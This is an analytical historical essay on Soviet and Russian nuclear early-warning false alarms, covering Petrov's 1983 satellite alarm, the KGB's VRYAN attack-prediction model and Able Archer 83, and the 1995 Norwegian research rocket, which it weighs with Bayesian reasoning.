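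The military formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982, although Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says it was not fully ready. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. By September 1983 seven satellites were operating. Each could watch the American bases for six hours a day, so on average fewer than two were watching at any moment.

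### Sunlight over Montana

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, give the most detailed explanation of what the satellite detected. They identify the satellite as Cosmos 1382, which was nearing the top of its orbit above northern Europe. In their account, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have hit the sun when the alarm sounded. They suggest that high clouds over Malmstrom, which would normally scatter sunlight in all directions, acted as mirrors near the autumn equinox and sent a much stronger beam toward the satellite. There was little air above the clouds to absorb it. As other clouds caught the light, the system counted more launches.

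They call this a guess. Podvig's launch records show that Cosmos 1382 was in service at the time, but they don't support the article's figure of nine working satellites, a number Oko first reached in 1987. The straight line is harder to accept. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, it was early afternoon in Montana, and the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon while the satellite was no more than 12 degrees up. The two could have been on opposite sides of the base, but they could not have formed a straight line with it. A level mirror reflects light upward at the angle at which it arrived, so the reflecting surfaces would have had to tilt by at least 14 degrees to send sunlight toward the satellite.

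Separate evidence supports the broader explanation. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that a high-level commission blamed the software for processing the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. His source is a memoir by Yury Votintsev, the general who made the incident public in the 1990s. It therefore seems safe to say that the software mistook reflected sunlight for rocket plumes, while the role of mirror-like clouds over Malmstrom remains a plausible reconstruction. The failure involved an unusual natural input, and such inputs can also be missing from a learned detector's training data.

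Even the date is in some doubt. One semi-official Russian history puts the alarm in July 1983, which would rule out an equinox effect. *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), an article on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, suggests that July may be a mistake.

### What Petrov saw and reported

Petrov worked at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control center about 70 km southwest of Moscow. He was a software engineer and deputy head of the department that maintained the system's algorithms, so he had an unusually good knowledge of the program that was about to produce a false alarm. He also took regular 12-hour shifts as duty officer.

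Petrov recalled a siren and a red, back-lit screen with the word "launch" (BBC, *Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About a minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov gave the total as five in his interviews, and Forden and colleagues use the same figure. Podvig (2025) writes only of several missiles and notes that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are virtually nonexistent.

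The rating of "highest" added no evidence, since it came from the same processing that had misread the light and was bound to reflect the same error. According to Petrov, a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system confirmed it, and he was suspicious because this one had passed them all so cleanly.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Operators also saw no launch in the picture sent by the satellites. Petrov then telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He said that 23 minutes later he realized nothing had happened. These accounts don't give the exact time of the call, but a missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive from the United States, so he probably called within several minutes of the first siren.

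Petrov reported the alarm to his superiors as false, although in the popular version he kept it to himself. The BBC article opens by saying that he decided not to report it, but later describes his call. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), a discussion of AI in early warning, says that he "did not report an incoming attack", which is literally true but easy to misread. Podvig concludes that the computers had sent the alarm up the chain as far as the General Staff, which ran the armed forces, before Petrov gave his superiors his own assessment, so he could not have kept it secret.

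### What his reasons were worth

Petrov later said his confidence at the time was "50/50". He gave several reasons for his decision, some better than others.

Petrov's most famous reason for doubting the alarm was the number of missiles. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five. The strength of this argument depends on how sure he could be about American plans. Suppose the other evidence had suggested a 50% chance of attack, and that a system fault would show five or fewer missiles half the time. If 5% of real attacks would look that small, the probability of attack falls to about 9%. If 25% would, it falls only to about 33%.

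There were reasons to take the higher figure seriously. An attacker might begin with a few missiles to blind the defender. Postol (2022) shows how a single one-megaton explosion at 1,350 km could black out a large area of a warning radar's coverage and hide the missiles behind it. A small strike could also target the leadership. Ivan Yesin, then a senior officer in the Soviet missile forces, says in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that the great worry was a sudden attack on the Kremlin by American missiles based in Europe, which could arrive in only six to eight minutes. But those missiles were not yet in place that September, and Oko could not have detected them because it covered only the bases in the United States.

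Petrov also had to judge the size of any attack from a count that might still rise. It had gone from one to five within minutes, and the opening minutes of a large attack might look similar if the missiles left in groups.

A related but stronger argument is that five missiles from Montana could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. The low count was therefore a good reason to wait, even for someone unsure whether the missiles were real, because waiting would have done little military harm if they were. Podvig cites an interview with a Soviet missile official who said that the leadership might have ridden out a single launch, or even a single nuclear explosion, on the assumption that it was an accident.

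The outcome also depended on luck. Forden points out that if the glare had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake. Petrov's training would then have been a reason to believe the screen, as the realistic attack pattern was at NORAD in November 1979.

His second reason was that the system was new and false alarms were known to happen. This was sound, and he was well placed to judge it. By Bayes' rule, a detector that often raises false alarms has a lower likelihood ratio, so each alarm should shift belief less. But the argument applies to every alarm from the same system, including a true one. Operators who relied on it alone would ignore the satellites altogether.

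Petrov also had no confirmation from other sources. Ground radar had detected nothing, he told the Associated Press in an interview carried in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015). He trusted the radars more than the satellites. But Soviet radars stood around the country's borders and could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. During the first few minutes they would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of detections had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence either way. With only ten minutes left before the supposed impact, it would have been close to decisive evidence against an attack.

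The visual check was more useful, because a rocket plume might have appeared in the picture right away. But the pictures came from small telescopes on the same satellites, with the same viewing angle as the main sensor, so the visual check was weaker than confirmation from a separate system. A second satellite looking from elsewhere would have been better, but none of these accounts mentions what any other satellite saw.

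Podvig adds that Petrov thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely even at a tense time. This judgment about the base rate probably deserved more weight than the count of five missiles. Not everyone in Moscow would have shared it, since documents published by the National Security Archive show that Soviet officials feared a surprise attack that year.

### If he had confirmed the alarm

Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, called the incident "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war" in a 2000 television interview quoted in Bright Star Sound. Podvig considers a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely". They disagree mostly about Soviet procedure, not about what Petrov did.

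Petrov was several levels below anyone who could act. His center reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defense Forces, which reported to the General Staff. Officers at each level could assess the alarm themselves. If the General Staff accepted it, its duty officer would set up a conference call with the political and military leaders.

Those leaders would first have had to issue a preliminary command, which opened the communication links that a launch order would use. Without it, Soviet forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After the preliminary command, the General Staff would have waited for confirmation, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was preparing to fire back while an attack was still arriving, but even under that plan it would have waited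 for the first explosions.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, also played down Petrov's role, but for a slightly different reason. He told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. Podvig's version requires stronger evidence than Dvorkin's, but in both, the satellite warning alone was not enough. Because no missiles were coming, the radars would have continued to show nothing. From about halfway through the supposed flight, the lack of radar detections would have counted as evidence against the alarm, whatever Petrov had said.

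In an earlier false alarm, nobody at Petrov's level stopped the warning, and higher command had to catch the error. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the equipment to a senior party official, but did not notify headquarters. An alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached every higher command center, including the General Staff. The army command center called it off about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land, and nobody activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

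Petrov believed that another officer would have raised the alarm, because his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders. An incident in the mid-1970s offers some evidence against this. A technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces, and officers at all but one recognized the error and did not carry out the order. However, those officers had to doubt an order rather than a report of missiles already in flight.

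The case for Blair's view depends on facts that nobody outside the Soviet leadership can know. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear how launch authority was arranged at the time. Podvig accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning alone. Yesin, describing the tension of that November, recalled that commanders feared the general secretary would take too long to decide, and that exercises allowed three or four minutes for the decision. Officers with that fear may not have felt able to wait for explosions. But Yesin also explained that regiments moved their missiles into the field so that they would survive until an order came, which fits a plan to absorb a first strike.

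Podvig's account is more convincing because it relies on how the command system worked, while Blair's remark gives no comparable detail. In 2022 Podvig wrote that somebody would certainly have recognized the alarm as false, but in 2025 he wrote that this was likely. He also concedes that "we simply don't know" what would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The most likely result would have been a longer and more frightening alarm, with some chance of a preliminary command. Petrov made that less likely, and he could not have known how many other safeguards there were.

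### After the alarm

The minister of defense had what one Russian history calls a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. Petrov was at first praised and promised a reward, then reprimanded for errors in his logbook. He thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the military had rushed a flawed system into service.

Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. In spring 1984 the Soviet Union also placed an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, at 24 degrees west. It viewed the American bases at the same shallow angle as the other Oko satellites but from a different direction, so the sun was unlikely to dazzle it and the others at the same time. Forden and colleagues link this satellite to the false alarm, which may have made the work more urgent. But the plan predated the alarm, since the Soviet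 Union had registered that orbital position in 1981 and had planned to start using it in 1982. Satellites that could look straight down at the Earth followed in 1991.

If Podvig is right, the most important safeguard in 1983 was the decision not to launch on warning, and that safeguard is less certain now. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks the actual procedures may not have changed, but that actually adopting launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. The satellites that would supply part of that data have been deteriorating. The title of a December 2025 post in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* describes them as "not in good shape".

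## VRYAN, the Soviet computer model of surprise attack

Soviet satellites and radars could give warning only after a missile had left the ground. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, wanted to know much earlier if an American attack was becoming likely, so it built a computer model. The model's name, VRYAN, came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". In some documents it is called RYaN, without the word for "surprise". VRYAN's designers had to put a number on the risk that American leaders would decide to attack, whereas a missile sensor measures something physical, such as heat or a radar echo.

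Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review of US intelligence that the government released in 2015. Censors removed the identities of the board's sources, and the board qualifies many details with "reportedly". US intelligence first received a good description of the model in 1987, after the tension it dealt with had passed.

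### A score for Soviet power

The KGB developed VRYAN in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the Soviet Union and the United States without such a model. Its designers assumed that the United States might strike first if it gained decisive overall superiority. The model therefore estimated the two countries' relative strength, and it accounted for American plans only through this assumption.

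VRYAN's database held 40,000 weighted elements. The board did not know what the individual elements were and did not report their weights. The elements reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from economists and military specialists. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

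The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | Fixed value for the combined economic, military and political power of the United States |
| 70 | Soviet score that would give a desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Soviet score at which the experts thought the country safe from a first strike |
| 45 | Soviet score that the model had calculated by 1984 |
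| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* treats the score of 45 as a projection, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes it as the model's calculation of how far Soviet power had already fallen. It is the only dated score in the board's report, so we can't tell from the report how fast the score was falling or where it stood in the tense autumn of 1983.

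The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to one passage, the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks, but censors removed the words leading up to it, so readers can't tell who made the claim or how reliable that person was. The board found no sign that the Politburo had drawn up contingency plans based on the scores. It also thought the model had no link to military operational plans, and could not tell how much the results influenced the Politburo.

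Soviet leaders had some reason to take the numbers seriously. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the weakness shown by the model was probably real. The board concluded from US simulations designed to approximate VRYAN that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The inference from Soviet weakness to an American attack was more doubtful.

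### The search for signs of attack

VRYAN was also the name of a worldwide intelligence effort. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new US administration was actively preparing for war, and he made warning of an attack their top collection priority. Soviet military intelligence and allied services joined the effort. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, dates the KGB's joint work on VRYAN with the Stasi, the East German security service, to 1981–1989.

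The officers had to look for signs of preparation for an attack rather than measure national power. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes the indicators, based on Stasi files. They included unusually full parking lots at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, blood drives, museums moving their collections to safety and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB also asked its officers to watch the movement of gold, jewelry and rare paintings.

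A sensible warning sign can carry almost no information. For example, a government about to fight a nuclear war might well collect blood, but health services collect it every year. Nobody could calculate the likelihood ratio of a blood drive, because the KGB could count blood drives in ordinary years but had no way to count them before nuclear attacks.

Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. That October Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to come. Officials did not finalize the list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign espionage, considered the project a "burdensome waste of time".

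This seems to contradict the board's statement that the model went into use in 1979. Two programs probably shared a name. One used statistics to score national power, and the other, still unfinished in 1983, was meant to combine incoming signs of attack. This is an inference, and if both accounts describe the same program, the score of 45 came from a much less finished system than the board believed.

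### How the reports fed on themselves

In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report on VRYAN every two weeks, even when they had nothing new. The best evidence of what happened next comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British.

None of the London officers who handled political reporting for VRYAN believed that an attack was near, but Moscow kept asking for signs of one, so they sent what they could find. In March 1984 the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a top-priority message "of strategic importance". KGB reports normally left out their specific sources, so the reader in Moscow could not easily tell that the message came from the press. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. When the station passed on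 a story about a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters singled it out as especially interesting.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle". Worried leaders asked for signs of attack, and officers supplied them because they had been asked, which gave the leaders more reason to worry.

Suppose an analyst puts the odds that an attack is in preparation at 1 to 10,000 and doubles them after each fortnightly report. After 14 reports, or a little over six months, the analyst will think an attack more likely than not. But if the station would have sent those reports whatever the Americans were doing, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and by Bayes' rule the odds should still be 1 to 10,000. Reports from more stations wouldn't help if they all worked from the same list. The KGB may never have calculated odds this way, but anyone who reads each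 alarming report as fresh evidence makes the same mistake.

The order to report even when there was no news could have been a safeguard, because a search that finds nothing is evidence against an attack. But it would have worked only if officers felt free to report finding nothing and Moscow gave those reports due weight. The London residency often didn't send its fortnightly report until Moscow reminded it.

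The part of the cycle that ran through people is much better documented than any effect it had on the computer. The board says that innocuous items from public sources entered the database, where they would have counted as evidence, but it doesn't explain how a blood drive could change a score for relative Soviet power.

Some of the signs were also genuine. The National Interest describes US bombers that flew toward the Soviet Union over the North Pole and turned back just short of its airspace. In August 1981 a fleet of 83 American and allied ships entered the Norwegian Sea undetected. These operations were better evidence of hostility than a blood drive, but they were at least as consistent with a policy of intimidation as with a plan to attack. The board did not try to match such operations with Soviet reactions.

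### Scores without outcomes

Nobody could test VRYAN's scores against later events. The thresholds of 40 and 60 could not have come from a record of past nuclear attacks, since there was none. When the model produced a score of 45, which is above the critical threshold, and no attack followed, the outcome was as consistent with a worthless model as with a sound one. Even a score of 39 followed by peace would have been weak evidence against the model, because its designers claimed only that superiority might tempt the United States to attack. And if Soviet leaders had struck first because of a low score, they would never have learned whether the Americans had been about to attack.

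Some parts of the model were easier to test than its premise about American behavior. Soviet economists could compare its figures for output or manpower with later statistics, which might have made the whole model look well founded. The premise had one rough test in the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and it did not attack the Soviet Union. That single case counts somewhat against the premise.

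People did eventually learn from the lack of an attack. According to the board, Soviet leaders had expected one for more than two years, and the urgency had faded by late 1984. When the acting head of the London station raised VRYAN with a friend at headquarters in January 1985, the friend answered with "a strong Russian expletive". But the requirement still ranked third among the KGB's collection priorities in 1989, and according to Miles, the project ended in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

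### Able Archer 83

NATO's Able Archer exercise of 7–11 November 1983 was the closest thing to a test of whether these warnings changed Soviet behavior. In this yearly exercise, headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of US bases and look for signs of an impending attack.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that Soviet forces also reacted. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board had previously seen some of these measures only during crises.

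Miles argues that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. But the board says the flight ban lasted until 10 November and the alert was over by the 11th. If so, the argument is much weaker, because the Soviet precautions would have covered most of the nuclear phase.

Moscow also had better sources than its indicator lists. Soviet officers monitored the circuits that NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognize a real order. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. These sources were closer to any decision to attack than indicators such as a full parking lot, which could have many explanations.

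None of this shows that the model's output influenced anyone. Neither the board nor Miles cites a score from that week or an official who relied on one. According to Miles, none of the KGB documents Gordievsky later published directly links Able Archer to RYaN. In their exercises, the Soviets had long assumed that a NATO attack would begin under cover of maneuvers, and that assumption is enough to explain the precautions without the model.

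Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought this decision fortunate but uninformed, because nobody had told him what the Soviet activity might mean. An American alert would have given KGB officers a real sign to report.

### How real the fear was

In May 1984 a US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders "do not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict". It found no general mobilization and described the Soviet talk of war as propaganda, meant partly to stop the deployment of new American missiles in Europe. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later said the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans".

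The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the estimate far too confident. The analysts had admitted in it that they knew little about the leaders' thinking. They had also treated missing data as reassuring, by assuming that military units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. Some Soviet measures were expensive if they were meant only as propaganda. In 1984, for the first time since the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the army did not lend its trucks and soldiers for the harvest. The board wanted analysts to give each explanation two weights, one for its likelihood and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Even an analyst who thought the Soviet leaders were probably not really afraid would then have had to tell the president how dangerous it might be to ignore the possibility.

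Miles relies on Warsaw Pact archives and interviews with former officials, who mostly deny that anyone expected an attack. His best evidence is that the Politburo's first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business, whereas it had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Miles also argues that officers who expected a surprise attack would not have dismissed the satellite alarm of 26 September so readily.

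The interviews are less reliable. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior General Staff officer at the time, said in 1991 that "war was not considered imminent", yet the board cites a report that he called war "imminent" in 1984. Jones (2013) notes in *The 1983 War Scare* that Akhromeyev did not remember the name Able Archer but described Autumn Forge, the larger exercise series that included it, as among the most dangerous. Other officials who had never heard of Able Archer may have known the exercise as Autumn Forge.

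Jones concludes that the fear was partly real and partly propaganda, which fits the evidence best. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* likewise presents Soviet documents as showing that senior officials feared a first strike "to varying degrees". Miles is more convincing about November 1983, when the top leadership did not behave as if it expected an attack that week. The board is more convincing about the longer period, because officials shortened submarine launch times and disrupted a harvest, which they would not have done merely for show.

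Andropov's remarks suggest a fear of war through miscalculation, which neither side's indicators were designed to measure. In July 1981 he told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". In June 1983, as Soviet leader, he met the American envoy Averell Harriman and warned him four times that miscalculation could lead to nuclear war.

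## The Norwegian research rocket of 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a real rocket rising from northern Norway. For several minutes, officers could not tell whether it was a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments, and Norway had sent out notice of the launch five weeks earlier.

### Why it looked like a Trident

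Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket from the island of Andøya at about 06:24 UTC, or 09:24 in Moscow. According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, the rocket was meant to study a fountain of charged gas that shoots thousands of miles into space from the sunlit side of the upper atmosphere. The instruments flew north over the Svalbard islands, reached an altitude of nearly 1,500 km and came down on the polar ice.

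The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII. It was bigger than any of the 607 research rockets Norway had launched since 1962, according to a Washington Post report by David Hoffman. *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate (Roberts, 1998), reprints the report, which is one of the fullest accounts of the alarm.

Forden and colleagues explain why the Norwegian rocket resembled a Trident, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile. The radar, near Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula, could not detect anything below its horizon, where the rocket dropped its first two stages. The third stage also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it into view. It then trailed the rest of the rocket at about the speed and distance of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage matched a Trident's second stage in height and speed, and the rocket shed its nosecone about where a Trident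 would.

The radar's resolution was too coarse to identify the rocket, and Forden and colleagues think its computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at this pattern. The matches were weaker evidence than their number suggests, because any multi-stage rocket of similar power would tend to produce several of them together.

General Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, said the rocket could have flown 3,500 km on a path chosen for distance, and that this was the distance to Moscow. His range figure is about right for a rocket that climbed so high, but Moscow is only about 1,850 km from Andøya, well within that range.

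The rocket was heading away from Russia, but one known attack plan involved a missile on such a path. Its course crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take from their main fields to Moscow. Nuclear explosions high above that route could have blinded the Russian radars and hidden the warheads behind them. Western officials told Hoffman that the Russians may also have feared a burst meant to disable their command system with an electromagnetic pulse. Until officers knew the rocket's direction, they also had to consider a direct strike on Moscow or on the submarine bases of the Kola Peninsula, which it could have reached in five or six minutes.

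Russian satellites provided some evidence against the blinding plan. They monitored the American land-based missile fields around the clock and would have shown that no missiles had been launched from them. But they could not reliably detect launches at sea, so the Russians had to rely mainly on radar to detect a submarine attack, without the second kind of sensor that dual phenomenology requires.

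### The notice

The Norwegian foreign ministry had sent its notice to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994 and asked them to inform their governments. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), which Podvig directs, published the text. The notice covered one Black Brant XII, "a four stage configuration", and two small weather rockets. The launches could happen on any day from 15 January to 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon local time. The notice also listed where each stage would fall, the last of them less than 500 km from the North Pole.

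It isn't publicly known where the notice stopped. The usual explanation is that it got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) says that it never reached Russian officials at all. In 2005 Podvig suggested that somebody might have registered the notice as another routine launch, without anyone noticing that the rocket would be much bigger than usual. By 2025 he thought it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps their command center, had never received it. Sokolov also said that his forces "were not informed", though he had an obvious interest in blaming somebody else.

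The notice itself also had weaknesses. It was written partly for ships, so it gave impact areas but not the rocket's peak height, and it did not indicate that the rocket was unusually large. It told the embassies that no reply was necessary, so Norway had no way to learn that the message had gone astray. The launch window covered 189 hours over 27 mornings, for a flight of less than half an hour. Even a radar crew with the notice would have had to compare the rocket's track with the listed impact areas.

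### From detection to all-clear

Russia has never officially disclosed the details (PONARS Eurasia, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*), so the sequence of events comes from interviews and later reconstructions.

According to Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the president's nuclear command case, the radar operators feared being reprimanded for a false alarm, but they also feared missing a real threat. They remembered Mathias Rust, a young German who had flown a small plane through Soviet air defenses in 1987 and landed in Red Square. They accurately reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty also preferred to pass the alert upward rather than take the blame for a disaster.

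In Devyanin's account, the alert then activated three command cases, called Cheget, held by President Boris Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. A Cheget displays warning data and lets the president give permission to fire, but the General Staff sends the launch order. The three men conferred by telephone and followed the rocket on their terminals.

*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) reports that the rocket's separating stages looked like several missiles. After about eight minutes, senior officers determined that the rocket was heading far out to sea. In a Frontline interview, Blair said that Russian procedure allowed ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide whether to retaliate.

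Forden and colleagues cite reports that the Russians ended the alert after tracking the rocket for roughly ten minutes, when it was near its peak. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) reports that they followed it past the peak. These accounts are compatible, because a rocket takes 11 or 12 minutes to climb to 1,500 km, and officers may have kept watching after the alert ended. A Russian newspaper's figure of about half an hour is harder to accept for the alarm itself, since the whole flight took less than 25 minutes.

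The radar correctly detected a rocket launch, but people misjudged what the launch might mean. Further tracking corrected the mistake. Once a rocket's motors burn out, its path depends almost entirely on gravity, so each new radar reading narrows the area where it can land. Within minutes, the readings had ruled out a landing in Russia.

Tracking the rocket did less to rule out an attack meant to blind the radars, because a missile sent for that purpose would not need to land on Russian soil. The absence of launches from the American missile fields and the rocket's continued climb without exploding were better evidence against such an attack. The notice could have prevented the alarm by giving the crews a harmless explanation before the launch, along with a launch site and flight path to compare with what they saw.

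### Whether Yeltsin opened the case

Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time and had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". Many writers have accepted this, but Podvig does not. He found that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system confirmed it, and he cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin a day after the launch. That evidence comes from a 2014 message by Bruce Blair, who had earlier given one of the most vivid accounts of the suitcase being activated.

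Several people had reasons to exaggerate the incident. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects Russian press reports about it. Kommersant suggested within days that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was going badly. Izvestia reported in 1997 that the warning forces were resisting a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces and welcomed a chance to show the president how useful they were. Early news reports were also unreliable. On the day of the launch, Interfax announced that Russian defenses had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defenses in the region.

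The alarm probably reached the command center of the early-warning army, but there is no proof that it reached Yeltsin while the rocket was still in the air.

### How close it came

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control writer, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's senior officers were believed to have told him he had to launch. Nothing in the accounts by Devyanin, Sokolov or Blair supports this. By contrast, Vladimir Dvorkin, who then directed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger, "none at all". Alexander Pikayev, who surveyed Russia's warning system in 1997, argued in Frontline's *alexander pikayev* that the episode showed that the system was efficient. Podvig rated the episode's danger at 3 out of 10.

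The nuclear forces' actions suggest a limited alert. Blair says they received some orders to increase their readiness, but nobody moved the mobile missiles out of their garages or loaded warheads onto bombers, steps he would expect if commanders had believed the attack was real. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reportedly did not even reach the launch teams. Both accounts can be right if the orders stopped at higher headquarters. Speaking to Congress, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, described the Russian reaction as "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness".

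The main disagreement is over whether Russia would have fired before any warhead landed. Blair and colleagues thought it was under strong pressure to do so. By 1997 Russia typically kept only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and one or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles in the field, while about 40 regiments sat in garages. The General Staff evidently feared that after an American attack only tens of missiles would be left to fire.

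Podvig also expects few missiles to survive, but he thinks the planners had accepted this. One Soviet document he cites assumed that about 15% of mobile launchers would survive and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. This evidence is weaker for 1995, when money was short and more of the force was stuck at its bases.

Podvig also argues that the Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile, and that the standard procedure was still to wait for explosions, as in 1983. This argument is stronger than his other one because it holds whether or not Yeltsin opened the case. No account describes Yeltsin and his commanders issuing even the preliminary command. The danger that morning was therefore probably small.

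Blair agrees that the calm political situation made the episode less dangerous, but he worries more about the same alarm during a crisis. Bayes' rule shows why the setting matters. Suppose a radar track like this one is 100 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. Officers who put the chance of attack at 1 in a million before seeing the track should raise it to about 1 in 10,000. If a crisis has already raised their estimate to 1 in 1,000, the same track should raise it to about 9%. Waiting for explosions would protect against a mistaken launch in both cases, but only if leaders kept to that procedure under pressure.

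### Launch notices and shared warning since 1995

Norway changed its notification procedures after the alarm. When it launched another research rocket in January 1999, a Russian military spokesman calmly announced that Russian sensors had detected it and that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*. The rocket was probably another Black Brant XII, since NASA was preparing one at Andøya for a similar mission. The Jamestown Foundation thought Russian computers might have become better at telling research rockets from missiles, but a notice that reached the right people would be enough on its own to explain the calm response.

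American proposals went beyond notices. In September 1998 President Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to work together to reduce the risk of false alarms, and the United States offered to set up a joint center in Moscow where officers from both countries would sit in the same room and could see each other's warning displays. The two countries ran a version of the center over the New Year's weekend of 2000, in case the date change disrupted their computers. The US Congressional Budget Office also considered sending Russia filtered American satellite data over a dedicated telephone line, for about $5 million over five years. The United States could also have paid about $200 million to launch seven warning satellites that Russia had built but left on the ground.

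Forden doubted that the joint center would achieve much, because Russia would never believe that the United States would pass on news of its own attack. A blank American screen would therefore not reassure anyone in Moscow. Pentagon officials admitted that in 1995 the center would only have helped to deliver the launch notice. Forden's objection is a good one against relying on American data to rule out an American attack, but it understates the center's value in preventing a repeat of 1995, when delivering the notice would probably have been enough to prevent the alarm.

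Blair and colleagues wanted to give leaders more time instead. They proposed that crews pin open the switches that ignite the missiles' motors, so that somebody would have to enter each silo before its missile could fire. With that delay, officers could have tracked the Norwegian rocket all the way down without facing a ten-minute deadline.

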